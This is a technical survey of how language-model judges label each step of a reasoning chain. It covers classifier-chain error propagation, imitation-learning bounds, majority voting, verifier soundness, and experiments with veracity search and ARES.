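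Their remedy is to train each classifier on predicted earlier labels, so that it learns how far to rely on them. Across eleven data sets, this significantly reduced the share of wrong labels on eight and increased it on three, but the original chains usually did better on exact match. On a yeast data set, as in the two-state model, the method with higher Hamming similarity did worse on exact match. The modified chains got 79.3% of labels right, compared with 77.6% for the originals, but 15.3% of whole lists, compared with 19.0%.

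These results may understate the risk for a prompted language model. Senge and colleagues argue that chaining can neither help nor do much harm when the labels are unrelated, because a classifier will mostly learn to ignore the earlier ones. A language model that has only been prompted has had no such training, so it may rely on earlier labels even when they contain no useful information.

### When earlier labels help

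Earlier labels contain information if the true labels depend on one another, as they do under soundness when one step uses another.

A real judge can save work by relying on its earlier labels, which an ideal judge would never need because it could work everything out from the text. At step 3 of the bakery chain, a real judge can either calculate 3 × 5 again or rely on its label for step 2. Suppose recalculating gives the right answer with probability $q$, and the label is right with probability $s$. If the judge can also check the addition in step 3 perfectly, relying on the label is better whenever $s > q$.

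Whether a judge should trust its previous label can depend on how far along the chain it is. Suppose every step uses the one before, and a judge always trusts its previous label and makes a new mistake 5% of the time. If every label after a mistake is also wrong, the label at step $k$ is right with probability $0.95^k$, which drops below 0.8 at step 5. A judge that could check each step from scratch with 80% accuracy should therefore trust its previous labels at first and later switch to checking from scratch. Senge and colleagues' third data set shows a similar pattern, with chaining helping early and hurting later.

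Read and colleagues describe another way in which earlier labels can make later ones easier to predict. A classifier that can only draw a straight boundary can't recognise "exactly one of these two inputs is 1". But if an earlier label records whether at least one input is 1, the classifier can get the answer by doubling that label and subtracting both inputs. This explains why chains often beat separate classifiers even on individual labels. Read and colleagues add that the advantage shrinks when each classifier is powerful enough to work out the answer without earlier labels. By the same reasoning, a weak judge has more to gain from its earlier labels than a strong one, although its labels are also more often wrong.

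Errors in two steps can also be correlated when neither step uses the other. Suppose half of all chains come from a careful writer who gets 5% of steps wrong and half from a careless one who gets 40% wrong. Before reading a chain, the judge should expect errors in 22.5% of its steps. If the first step is incorrect, the writer is probably the careless one, and the chance of an error in the next step rises to 36%. A judge is therefore right to become more suspicious after an "incorrect" label, as long as that label is accurate. But if researchers plant errors independently, with the same probability at every step, and the judge applies a standard such as truth, earlier labels provide no information about later steps.

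### Compounding errors in imitation learning

In *imitation learning*, a program learns a task such as driving from an expert's example. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the usual way of training such a program leads to compounding errors, with a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average error rate in the situations that the *expert* encounters, and let each of the $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. Then

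$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. Roughly speaking, the chance of making any mistake while still on the expert's path is at most $T\varepsilon$, and one mistake can spoil at most $T$ steps.

To apply this to labelling, let the expert be a perfect judge and count each wrong label as one mistake. The situation at each step is the chain so far with its labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the recursive judge's error rate when all the earlier labels are right, which is $1 - a$ in the two-state model. A perfect judge makes no mistakes, so the recursive judge makes at most $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. For ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is ten wrong labels out of ten, which no judge could exceed anyway. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the limit is two, while the two-state model predicts 1.04 mistakes if $b = 0$ and 0.30 if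 $b = 0.6$.

Mistakes really can grow with the square of the length. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The two-state model gives exactly this formula if $a = 1 - \varepsilon$ and $b = \varepsilon$. After a mistake, such a predictor gets the next label wrong with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the same probability with which it gets the next label right after a correct one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it makes 3.2 mistakes in ten steps on average, compared with one if its mistakes were independent, and in very long sequences it is right only half the time. A judge would behave like this if it decided each label only by whether the step was as good as the previous one, without rechecking the previous one.

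A real judge may do better than this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake. For example, a driver who leaves the road is somewhere new and may not know how to return. A wrong label, however, leaves the chain unchanged, so the judge can still check every remaining step.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for cases where recovery is possible. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error rate over $T$ steps in the situations the *learner* encounters. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For labels, $u$ is at most 1, because a perfect judge would get every remaining label right regardless of the mistake, so the bound is $T\varepsilon$. For a recursive judge, this $\varepsilon$ has to be measured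 with the judge's own earlier labels in the prompt. Testing with true earlier labels gives $a$, which can be well above the accuracy the judge reaches with its own.

Binary labels also rule out an even worse form of compounding, because a label is either right or wrong and can't start slightly off and drift further. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, and the system is unstable, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

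### What voting can remove

If each of the 50 votes in majority-vote labelling had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, counting ties as mistakes. But all the votes come from one model reading the same prompt, so they tend to be wrong about the same steps. The table shows three judges whose single votes are right 60% of the time on average.

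| Accuracy of a single vote | Average | Majority of 50 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every step | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 on 70% of steps, 0.25 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 on half of the steps, 0.4 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.53 |

As the number of votes grows, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches the share of steps on which a single vote is right more than half the time. Voting therefore makes the third judge less accurate, because it reduces a 40% chance of being right to a much smaller one.

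Voting is quite good at stopping errors from carrying over. Suppose only 20% of the lists label step 2 correctly, so the vote gets it wrong. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, the share of lists that label step 3 correctly is still $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66$, so the vote will very probably get step 3 right. With $b = 0.3$, the share drops to 0.42, and the vote will probably get both steps wrong. If $a$ is above one half, a wrong majority on one step can produce an expected wrong majority on the next only if $b$ is below one half.

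Senge and colleagues describe another way to limit error propagation in classifier chains, which is to combine chains with different random label orders, so that a label that comes late in one chain comes early in another. *Scalable Multi-Output Label Prediction* (2015) also uses an ensemble rather than searching through possible label orders. Repeated votes by a judge that always labels the steps in their written order lack this advantage because the same steps always come first.

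As the bakery example in the previous section showed, the majority labels can form a list that the judge never wrote, and that list can be more accurate than any the judge did write. If each vote is independently right with probability 0.6, a given list of ten labels is entirely right only 0.6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 50 lists is entirely right is 26%. The majority labels are all right 36% of the time, so in some chains voting produces a perfect list that is not among the samples.

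If every sampled list is consistent under soundness, at least as many lists accept a premise as accept the step that uses it. So if the majority vote accepts a step, it also accepts the step's premises. The vote can still reject a valid step whose premises it accepts, as it did with the addition in the bakery chain.

Senge and colleagues tried a general repair for unlikely combinations, replacing each predicted list with the most similar one in the training data. This improved most of their results, especially exact match. A judge could similarly pick the sampled list closest to the majority labels. In the bakery example, though, this rule could not choose between the three lists, because each differs from the majority in exactly one label.

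### Learned verifiers and the price of soundness

The theory so far takes the judge's accuracy as given. A separate line of work studies how many labelled examples it takes to learn a good judge, or *verifier*. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) starts with a finite set $H$ of candidate verifiers, at least one of which is perfect. A verifier takes the problem and the steps so far as input and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the latest step follows, assuming the earlier steps are correct. It checks the chain one step at a time, and the first step it marks "no" is its predicted first error. Its input contains no labels, so this is a version of stepwise labelling without labels.

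If the chains come from a fixed source, a learner can pick any candidate that makes no mistakes on

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labelled chains. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its error rate on new chains will be at most $\varepsilon$. The proof is short. A candidate with a higher error rate gets through $m$ chains without a mistake with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and there are at most $|H|$ such candidates. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, about 370 chains are enough.

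This result no longer applies if a model keeps rewriting a rejected step until the verifier accepts it. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of 20 wrong attempts is 64%. The rewritten chains may also differ a lot from the training data. Balcan and colleagues therefore study verifiers that never accept a wrong chain. In the general case, where a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only a random one, the number of examples needed to learn such a verifier can grow in proportion to $|H|$ instead of its logarithm.

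*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed source. Chains arrive one at a time in any order, possibly chosen to cause trouble. The verifier names the first faulty step or accepts the whole chain, and then learns the right answer. It makes a *soundness mistake* when it accepts a wrong step, either by naming the error too late or by missing it. It makes a *completeness mistake* when it rejects a correct step by naming the error too early. Soundness here is a property of the verifier and differs from the soundness of a single step.

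If the verifier may make both kinds of mistake, it can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates the verifier makes at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each mistake can then eliminate as few as one candidate, so the limit is $|H| - 1$, or 999,999.

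That limit can be reached. Suppose exactly one of $n$ possible steps is wrong, and each candidate rejects a different one. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step may have to reject all $n - 1$ correct steps before it knows which one is wrong. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake can accept every step until it reaches the wrong one, making only one mistake in total.

For a million candidates of any kind, a bound in the same work gives these limits:

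| Soundness mistakes allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

The number of completeness mistakes a verifier must make to avoid soundness mistakes depends on the set of candidates. Sometimes perfect soundness requires no extra mistakes. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, a verifier can accept only the moves it already knows are allowed. It learns a new move from each wrong rejection, so it never makes more mistakes than there are possible moves, and this number is the logarithm of the number of candidates. For one infinite set of candidates based on geometry, however, the verifier must be allowed a certain number of soundness mistakes, because with fewer, no number of completeness mistakes is enough.

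The theory also shows how a verifier can improve the model that writes the chains. Suppose the model has at least a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever all the steps so far are correct. Alone, it might complete a ten-step chain correctly only once in 1,024 attempts. Balcan and colleagues add a verifier that filters each step, and they let the model try again up to a set limit. To keep the chance of running out of attempts below 1%, the limit is 14 per step. If the model runs out, the system answers "I don't know". The rate of wrong chains depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, while the verifier's completeness mistakes mainly lead to more refusals.

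These results assume that a perfect verifier is among the candidates and that someone can supply the right answers during training, so they have little bearing on a language model that is only prompted to label steps. But one of them includes an example of another way for a mistake to spread. The verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and the model writing the chain then proposes a hidden wrong step much more often. A verifier trained only on a perfect judge's records has almost never seen that step, because a perfect judge never triggers this response.

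A verifier trained on chains that its own verdicts did not shape must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or accept wrong ones at a rate of at least about $d/m$, where $m$ is the number of training records and $d$ is the complexity (*VC dimension*) of the set of candidate verifiers. If the verifier trains on chains shaped by its own verdicts, its rate of wrong acceptances falls to about $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When a model rewrites its reasoning in response to labels, a wrong label changes the steps the verifier sees next, even if the verifier never sees that label again, and those steps may be unlike the ones it trained on.

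## Experiments with errors planted independently in each step

The theory leaves open how much a judge's earlier labels help or hurt in practice. The most direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran recursive, one-shot, written-reasoning and majority-vote labelling on the same chains. The first version of their paper, *Search-Based Correction of Reasoning Chains for Language Models* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025), covers logic and arithmetic, and the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 adds commonsense questions. They mainly wanted to test their own method, veracity search, so recursive labelling is only one of four baselines.

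### How the researchers planted the errors

The logic chains come from ProntoQA, a program that generates puzzles about made-up categories so that a model can't answer from memory. A proof starts with a fact ("Polly is a jompus"), applies a rule ("jompuses are overcast") and derives a new fact ("Polly is overcast"), which the next rule can use. Each use of a rule is a *hop*. Proofs have one to five hops, and a five-hop proof has eleven steps. Kim and colleagues take a correct proof and negate each statement with probability one half.

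The arithmetic chains answer grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each problem and its correct answer, had it write a chain, and assumed that every step was right. They then changed some of the numbers by adding or subtracting 1, doubling or halving, until half of the statements were wrong. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each.

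| Step | Original number | Number after planting | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eggs laid | 16 | 17 | incorrect |
| 2. Left after breakfast | 13 | 12 | incorrect |
| 3. Left after baking | 9 | 10 | incorrect |
| 4. Eggs to sell | 9 | 9 | correct |
| 5. Price per egg | 2 | 1 | incorrect |
| 6. Earnings | 18 | 18 | correct |
| 7. Check of the earnings | 18 | 18 | correct |

These errors don't carry over into later steps. If the first one had, Janet would have had 14 of the 17 eggs left after breakfast and earned 20 dollars. Instead, the number in step 2 is wrong because of a separate error, and the earnings are correct.

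Each step is therefore labelled by whether it is true, which has a clear answer even after the first mistake. This means the chains don't have to be cut off at that point, as Zhao and colleagues cut theirs in the computational-graph study.

The commonsense chains are written in ordinary sentences and answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

All the methods in the main comparison receive the correct final answer, which reveals the last label on the logic problems. A judge that used that answer and guessed the other ten labels in an eleven-step chain would score 0.55 on average.

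### Recursive labelling compared with the other procedures

The judges were two Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and two Llama models from Meta, with 3 and 8 billion. The table gives the average Hamming similarity that Kim and colleagues report. Each logic and arithmetic figure is an average over 1,000 chains.

| Task and judge | Recursive | One-shot | Written reasoning | Majority vote | Recursive minus one-shot |
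|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen 4B | 0.691 | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.603 | +0.101 |
| Logic, Qwen 8B | 0.667 | 0.683 | 0.384 | 0.692 | −0.016 |
| Logic, Llama 3B | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.459 | 0.514 | +0.032 |
| Logic, Llama 8B | 0.471 | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.536 | −0.059 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 4B | 0.540 | 0.620 | 0.614 | 0.623 | −0.080 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 8B | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.654 | −0.033 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3B | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.496 | 0.566 | +0.002 |
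| Arithmetic, Llama 8B | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.496 | 0.553 | +0.001 |
| Commonsense, Qwen 4B | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.695 | 0.521 | +0.090 |
| Commonsense, Qwen 8B | 0.509 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.533 | −0.025 |
| Commonsense, Llama 3B | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.504 | +0.001 |
| Commonsense, Llama 8B | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.535 | 0.505 | +0.003 |

The "±" after each of the paper's logic and arithmetic scores, as in 0.691 ± 0.167, gives the standard deviation across chains, not the uncertainty of the average. That uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of chains. For this score it is 0.167/√1000, or about 0.005. The difference between two procedures has a standard error of roughly 0.007, so the gaps of +0.101 and −0.080 for Qwen 4B are far too large to be sampling noise.

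If the commonsense scores vary about as much, recursion is ahead in three rows, behind in five and level in four. The average difference over all twelve rows is 0.001. The standard error covers only variation from the choice of problems, though. Kim and colleagues used one prompt per procedure, and a different wording might have changed a score by several points.

Recursion helps Qwen 4B on logic and hurts it on arithmetic. One possible reason is that a correct label gives the judge more information in logic. If "jompuses are not overcast" is labelled false, it follows that jompuses are overcast, and the judge can use this at the next step instead of searching the context again. If "17 eggs" is labelled false, the judge still has to work out the right number. The larger Qwen model doesn't fit this explanation, since recursion makes it slightly worse on all three tasks. It may need its earlier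 labels less, as the theory of classifier chains would suggest, but two models are too few to show that.

Many of the other scores are hard to interpret because the judges seem to have barely distinguished right steps from wrong ones. All the one-shot scores on commonsense lie between 0.50 and 0.53. On arithmetic, five of the six Llama scores for recursive, one-shot and majority-vote labelling lie between 0.566 and 0.568, and all five have the same standard deviation, 0.096. Two models using three procedures would be unlikely to agree this closely if they were checking the steps, so they probably gave nearly every step the same label. Such a judge can score above 0.5 if the numbers of right and wrong steps are unequal, as they must be in a chain of five, seven or nine steps. Recursion can't do better or worse than one-shot labelling if the judge gives every step the same label.

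Written reasoning produces both the best and the worst results of the four procedures. It scores 0.695 with Qwen 8B on arithmetic and with Qwen 4B on commonsense, but only 0.384 with Qwen 8B on logic. The logic score is about 18 standard errors below 0.5, so the judge can't have been guessing. Reversing all its labels would have raised the score to 0.616. The cause may be technical, such as reasoning that ended without a usable list of labels.

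Voting adds about 0.01 to one-shot labelling on logic and almost nothing on the other tasks. Independent votes would have raised 0.59 to almost 0.9, so most of the errors must have been on the same steps.

Kim and colleagues also varied the length of the logic proofs from one to five hops, and Hamming similarity stayed nearly constant for every procedure. For the judges that score well above chance, this result rules out the two-state model's worst case, where a judge never recovers from a wrong label. But it is consistent with both a judge that recovers fairly often and one with no carry-over at all.

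### Errors in one half of the chain

In a smaller experiment with Qwen 8B and 100 five-hop proofs, Kim and colleagues varied the location of the errors by negating the first half of the steps, the second half, or steps scattered through the whole chain. The last column of the table gives the calculated exact match for a judge whose mistakes are independent and for whom every step is equally easy. This is the highest exact match that independent mistakes allow for a given Hamming similarity.

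| Procedure and place of the errors | Hamming similarity | Exact match | Highest exact match with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, first half | 0.768 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Recursive, scattered | 0.679 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Recursive, second half | 0.707 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| One-shot, first half | 0.857 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| One-shot, scattered | 0.678 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-shot, second half | 0.684 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

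When the errors are in the first half, one-shot labelling gets more steps right, but recursive labelling labels 26 chains perfectly, while one-shot labelling labels none perfectly. The proportion for recursive labelling is 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is real.

Recursion's mistakes must be concentrated in fewer chains, because independent mistakes would have produced at most about 5 perfectly labelled chains out of 100. The two-state model from the previous section can reproduce both scores if the judge is right 88% of the time after a right label and 32% of the time after a wrong one. A judge with no carry-over can also reproduce them if it labels a quarter of the chains perfectly and gets 69% of steps right in the rest. If carry-over alone caused the clustering, the clustering should also appear in the other two layouts, but recursion's exact match there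 is about what independent mistakes would give.

Clustering of mistakes can't explain why one-shot labelling gets no chain entirely right. If the judge's mistakes were independent and all steps were equally easy, it would label about 18 chains perfectly, and clustering would only raise that number. The judge must mislabel at least one step in nearly every chain, but only about 1.6 steps per chain on average. This could happen if it always got one particular step wrong, or if its labels switched from false to true one or two steps late. It could also happen if the judge often returned too many or too few labels, since such a list can't match exactly. A recursive judge gives one label per query, so it can't return the wrong number of labels.

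The same table lets us check whether a judge's accuracy on a step depends on the steps around it. If accuracy depended only on the step's position and whether the step was false, the score for scattered errors should be the average of the scores for the first-half and second-half layouts, because each position is false in one of those layouts and true in the other. For one-shot labelling, that average is 0.77, but the scattered score is 0.68. For recursion, the figures are 0.74 and 0.68. The standard error of these gaps is about 0.02, so both judges do label more accurately when the errors come in one block.

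Label carry-over could cause this. A judge that tends to repeat its last label will do well in a block layout, where nine out of ten neighbouring pairs of steps have the same true label, but will gain nothing when only about half do. The steps also differ between layouts. When all the errors are in one half, the other half is an unbroken piece of proof, which may be easier to recognise as correct.

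### How veracity search works

Veracity search looks for the list of labels $v$ with the highest score $R(v)$, which is the probability of the labels times the probability of the correct answer given those labels. By Bayes' rule, this score is proportional to the probability of the labels given the answer, in a model where the labels come first and the answer depends on them. The four baselines instead show the judge the answer and then ask for labels. This can give a different result, because a language model can assign quite different probabilities to the same pieces of text when their order changes.

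For example, if the second step of the proof about Polly is negated, the correct labels are true, false, true. The question is whether Polly is overcast, and the correct answer is yes.

1. Polly is a jompus.
2. Jompuses are not overcast.
3. Polly is overcast.

There are eight possible lists. The probabilities below are invented, with T for true and F for false.

| Labels | Probability of the labels | Probability of "yes" after them | Score |
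|---|---|---|---|
| T T T | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 |
| T T F | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| **T F T** | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |
| T F F | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| F T T | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| F T F | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| F F T | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| F F F | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

A judge that chose the most likely label at each step, without using the answer, would write T T F. It would accept the false rule and then reject the true conclusion because the two conflict. These labels are probable because they are consistent with each other, but they make "yes" an unlikely answer.

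The search builds its first list of labels greedily. At each step, it scores both labels using only the chain so far, followed by the correct answer, and keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose the first label is T, and at the second step the model gives T a probability of 0.55 and "yes" after it a probability of 0.40, for a score of 0.22. If the figures for F are 0.25 and 0.80, its score is 0.20, and the search wrongly keeps T. If T T T then scores 0.110 at the third step and T T F scores 0.060, the starting list is T T T.

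**Single flips.** The search then accepts a random flip that changes the score from $R(v)$ to $R(v')$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1, \left(\frac{R(v')}{R(v)}\right)^{1/\tau}\right\},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$, flipping the first label would lower the score from 0.110 to 0.030, so the search would accept that flip 27% of the time. It would accept a flip of the third label 55% of the time. Flipping the second label raises the score to 0.143, so the search always accepts it and arrives at the correct list.

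The search can undo this early mistake because step 3 and the answer are already part of the score when it reconsiders step 2.

**Cooling.** Accepting some changes for the worse lets the search escape from a list that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. It can also make the search leave the best list. In the example, the search would accept a flip from T F T back to T T T with a probability of 8% at $\tau = 0.1$, 77% at $\tau = 1$ and 88% at $\tau = 2$. Kim and colleagues therefore start at a temperature of 2 and lower it gradually, a technique called *simulated annealing*. In their tests this worked slightly better than a constant temperature of 1, and a constant temperature of 0.1 left the search stuck.

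With 200 rounds, veracity search scores between 0.910 and 0.964 on logic and between 0.836 and 0.935 on commonsense, far above the four baselines. On arithmetic its scores are lower, from 0.614 to 0.751, but still the highest for every model. Kim and colleagues suggest that small numerical changes have little effect on the answer the model predicts. In the duck problem, the last two steps still give 18 dollars, so the model will probably predict 18 whether step 1 is labelled correct or incorrect. The second factor of the score then contains little information about that label.

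The method depends on the best-scoring lists also being the most accurate. To check this, Kim and colleagues scored all 128 possible lists for chains of seven steps, using 100 problems from each of two tasks. The correlation between a list's score and its Hamming similarity was 0.56 to 0.74 on logic and 0.67 to 0.79 on commonsense, depending on the model. This is encouraging, but most of the 128 lists are poor, and a correlation across all of them doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring list is right.

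When the search fails, it can mislabel several related steps at once. In one printed example, the context contains "numpuses are not wooden", and the chain ends with "numpuses are wooden" and "Max is wooden". The search labelled both of these steps true, even though the answer it was given implies that Max is not wooden. Flipping only one label would make the two inconsistent, so the score might drop before it could rise. The exact-match results also suggest that mistakes cluster in the same chains. With errors in the second half of the chain, the search labels 75% of chains perfectly, while independent mistakes with the same Hamming similarity would allow at most 55%. Kim and colleagues tried flipping up to three neighbouring labels together, but this changed the average scores by less than 0.01.

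### How much of the gain comes from going back

On 100 five-hop proofs with Qwen 4B, Kim and colleagues found that veracity search's greedy start alone, with no flips, did better than all the baselines. Like recursive labelling, the greedy start assigns labels in order, with the earlier labels in view, and never revises them. Labelling in this way therefore can't be the main reason recursive labelling scores so low, and the results suggest that veracity search doesn't beat it mainly by correcting early mistakes.

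The flips help, and results kept improving until about 100 rounds. But most of the advantage over the baselines must come from differences between the greedy start and the recursive judge. The greedy start compares the two labels by the probability of each together with the answer that follows, while the recursive judge writes a label after reading the answer. Their prompts also differ.

A seven-step chain has only 128 possible lists, fewer than the 200 rounds of the search, so a program could score them all. The search becomes important for longer chains, because an eleven-step chain has 2,048 lists and a twenty-step chain has more than a million.

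### A judge trained on the search's labels

Kim and colleagues train a judge on the search's labels, a method they call *amortized veracity inference*. "Amortized" means that the compute-intensive search happens once, during training, and the trained judge then gives its labels in a single attempt. The judge's prompt has the word "Unknown" in place of the answer.

For the logic task, Qwen 4B and Qwen 8B were trained on 5,000 four-hop proofs. One pass through the data took 16 minutes for the smaller model and 24 for the larger, and further passes brought no improvement. On five-hop proofs, the trained Qwen 8B scored 0.955, up from 0.665 for one-shot labelling by the untrained model, and Qwen 4B rose from 0.684 to 0.913. Each average covers 100 proofs, so the standard errors are about 0.01 to 0.02. The trained 8B judge nearly matches the search, which used the answer and scored 0.963 on scattered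 errors in five-hop proofs.

The trained model uses one-shot labelling, so it sees its own earlier labels as it writes each new one. In training, most of the earlier labels it saw were right, but when judging it has to continue from its own labels. Senge and colleagues identified this mismatch in classifier chains. The model still gets about 19 out of 20 labels right, so a judge can see its own earlier labels and still be highly accurate on this task, at least if it makes few mistakes to begin with.

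Part of what the model learned may be specific to the test. In both the training and the test proofs, about half of the statements are negated at random, and every correct statement appears in the context or follows from it, so a judge can learn to look for this kind of error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to the kinds of errors in the chains. They also tested it on chains written by models, where the search still did better than one-shot labelling.

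### Why the untrained judges score so low

The models evidently have much of the ability they need, since veracity search gets good labels from them without any training. The gap between the two methods can be large. With a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters on the commonsense task, Kim and colleagues report 0.524 for one-shot labelling and 0.980 for veracity search. Since the search shows that this model can recognise many false statements, its near-chance score in one-shot labelling probably comes from misinterpreting the task or the format.

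One possibility is that the judge applies a different standard. Suppose a judge applies validity perfectly, so that it checks each derived fact in a logic proof against the steps just before it. Since the errors are independent, there are four equally likely situations:

| Fact before it | Rule before it | What the judge does | Chance of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | accepts the true conclusion and rejects its negation | 1 |
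| intact | negated | accepts the false conclusion, which now follows, and rejects the true one | 0 |
| negated | intact | rejects both, since nothing follows | 1/2 |
| negated | negated | rejects both, since nothing follows | 1/2 |

The judge gets half of the labels on derived facts right, which is no better than chance. In an eleven-step proof, five steps are derived facts and the other six come from the context, so its Hamming similarity would be about 0.77 even if it never made a logical error. The answer could correct one more label, at the end of the chain. The better judges' scores of nearly 0.7 may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about what "correct" means. In the logic prompt for the search, Kim and colleagues ask whether each step follows from the context, which rules out the validity reading. Their printed baseline prompts omit the instructions.

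The printed prompts also contain labels that don't match their chains. The one-shot arithmetic prompt has the original duck problem, with 16 eggs, 13 after breakfast and so on, but its labels belong to the version with the planted errors, so it marks "16 eggs" as false. This is probably a mistake in preparing the appendix. If the actual prompts had the same fault, their worked examples would have taught the judges to label correct steps at random.

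### Separating carry-over from everything else

Independent errors are useful for studying label carry-over because earlier labels contain almost no information about later steps. A general tendency to repeat the last label, or to mark more steps wrong after finding an error, can therefore only do harm. Earlier labels can still save a real judge some work, as in the example of the negated rule about jompuses.

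Recursive and one-shot labelling both allow carry-over, so neither can serve as a control without carry-over. The two methods also differ in whether the judge sees later steps, in how many labels it gives per query and, on logic problems, possibly in the "self verified" tags. In the duck problem, for instance, step 4 has 9 eggs left to sell, which conflicts with the 10 eggs in step 3, but a recursive judge labels step 3 before it sees step 4.

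Any of these differences could change the scores by several points, and they could cancel one another out. Recursion scores 0.080 lower on arithmetic, possibly because wrong labels misled the judge or because the judge missed the later steps. It scores 0.101 higher on logic, where the earlier labels may have helped or answering one question at a time may have been easier. An average difference close to zero doesn't show that carry-over is harmless.

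The planted errors also lack a difficulty that real mistakes create. When a real mistake spreads, the later steps agree with it, and the chain can look consistent all the way to a wrong answer. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how a judge that checks whether each step is supported by the problem and the steps accepted so far can accept a plausible wrong step and first object further down, where the consequences become visible. In the duck problem, each planted number clashes with the numbers around it, so a judge can notice that something is wrong from the clash alone, and a wrong label on one step has no chain of matching errors to support it.

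## Experiments with planted errors that spread through the chain

When an error spreads through a chain, the later steps are consistent with it, unlike the steps around the independent errors that Kim and colleagues planted. Step 3 of the bakery chain uses the 18 from step 2 and adds correctly, so a judge that compares step 3 with the text above it has no basis for marking the step wrong.

One remedy is to remove rejected steps from the text before asking about the next one. In **verified-premise labelling**, the judge checks each step using only the given facts and the earlier steps it has accepted:

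$$\prod_{k=1}^{L} P(v_k \mid x, \{z_j : j < k,\ v_j = 1\}, z_k).$$

This is a form of recursive labelling, because earlier labels affect later ones. The labels determine which steps the judge can see, but the judge never reads the labels themselves. For example, if the judge rejects "3 × 5 = 18", it no longer sees that step when it judges "24 + 18 = 42", so no 18 appears in the steps above.

### How ARES works

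When the judge is unsure about a step, both keeping and removing that step are risky. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Weiqiu You and colleagues propose ARES (*Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability*), a method that keeps each step with the probability that it follows from what the method has kept so far. ARES repeats the whole process many times and averages the results.

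The given facts are $C_1, \dots, C_n$ and the steps are $C_{n+1}, \dots, C_{n+m}$. The judge is an *entailment model* $E(P, H)$, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the premises $P$ support the statement $H$. In the experiments it is mostly a prompted language model that picks one of seven answers, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts these answers to the scores 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

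Let $\alpha$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which claims ARES has kept, and $C(\alpha)$ the claims themselves. ARES keeps given fact $i$ with a probability $p_i$ that the user sets in advance. For step $k$, it splits each possible list $\alpha$ in two:

$$\Pr[\alpha, \text{keep}] = \Pr[\alpha]\, E(C(\alpha), C_{n+k}), \qquad \Pr[\alpha, \text{drop}] = \Pr[\alpha]\,\bigl(1 - E(C(\alpha), C_{n+k})\bigr).$$

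(The paper's formula leaves out the second case, but its algorithm includes it.) The score of step $k$ is the average support over all lists:

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \Pr[\alpha]\, E(C(\alpha), C_{n+k}).$$

Majority-vote labelling also averages over possible earlier labels, as an earlier section showed. There, though, the judge always sees every step.

With ten facts and nine earlier steps, there are already 524,288 lists, so ARES estimates the score from $N$ random draws:

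1. In each draw, keep each given fact with its probability $p_i$.
2. Ask the judge how well the claims kept in that draw support the next step.
3. Keep the step in that draw with the probability the judge returned.
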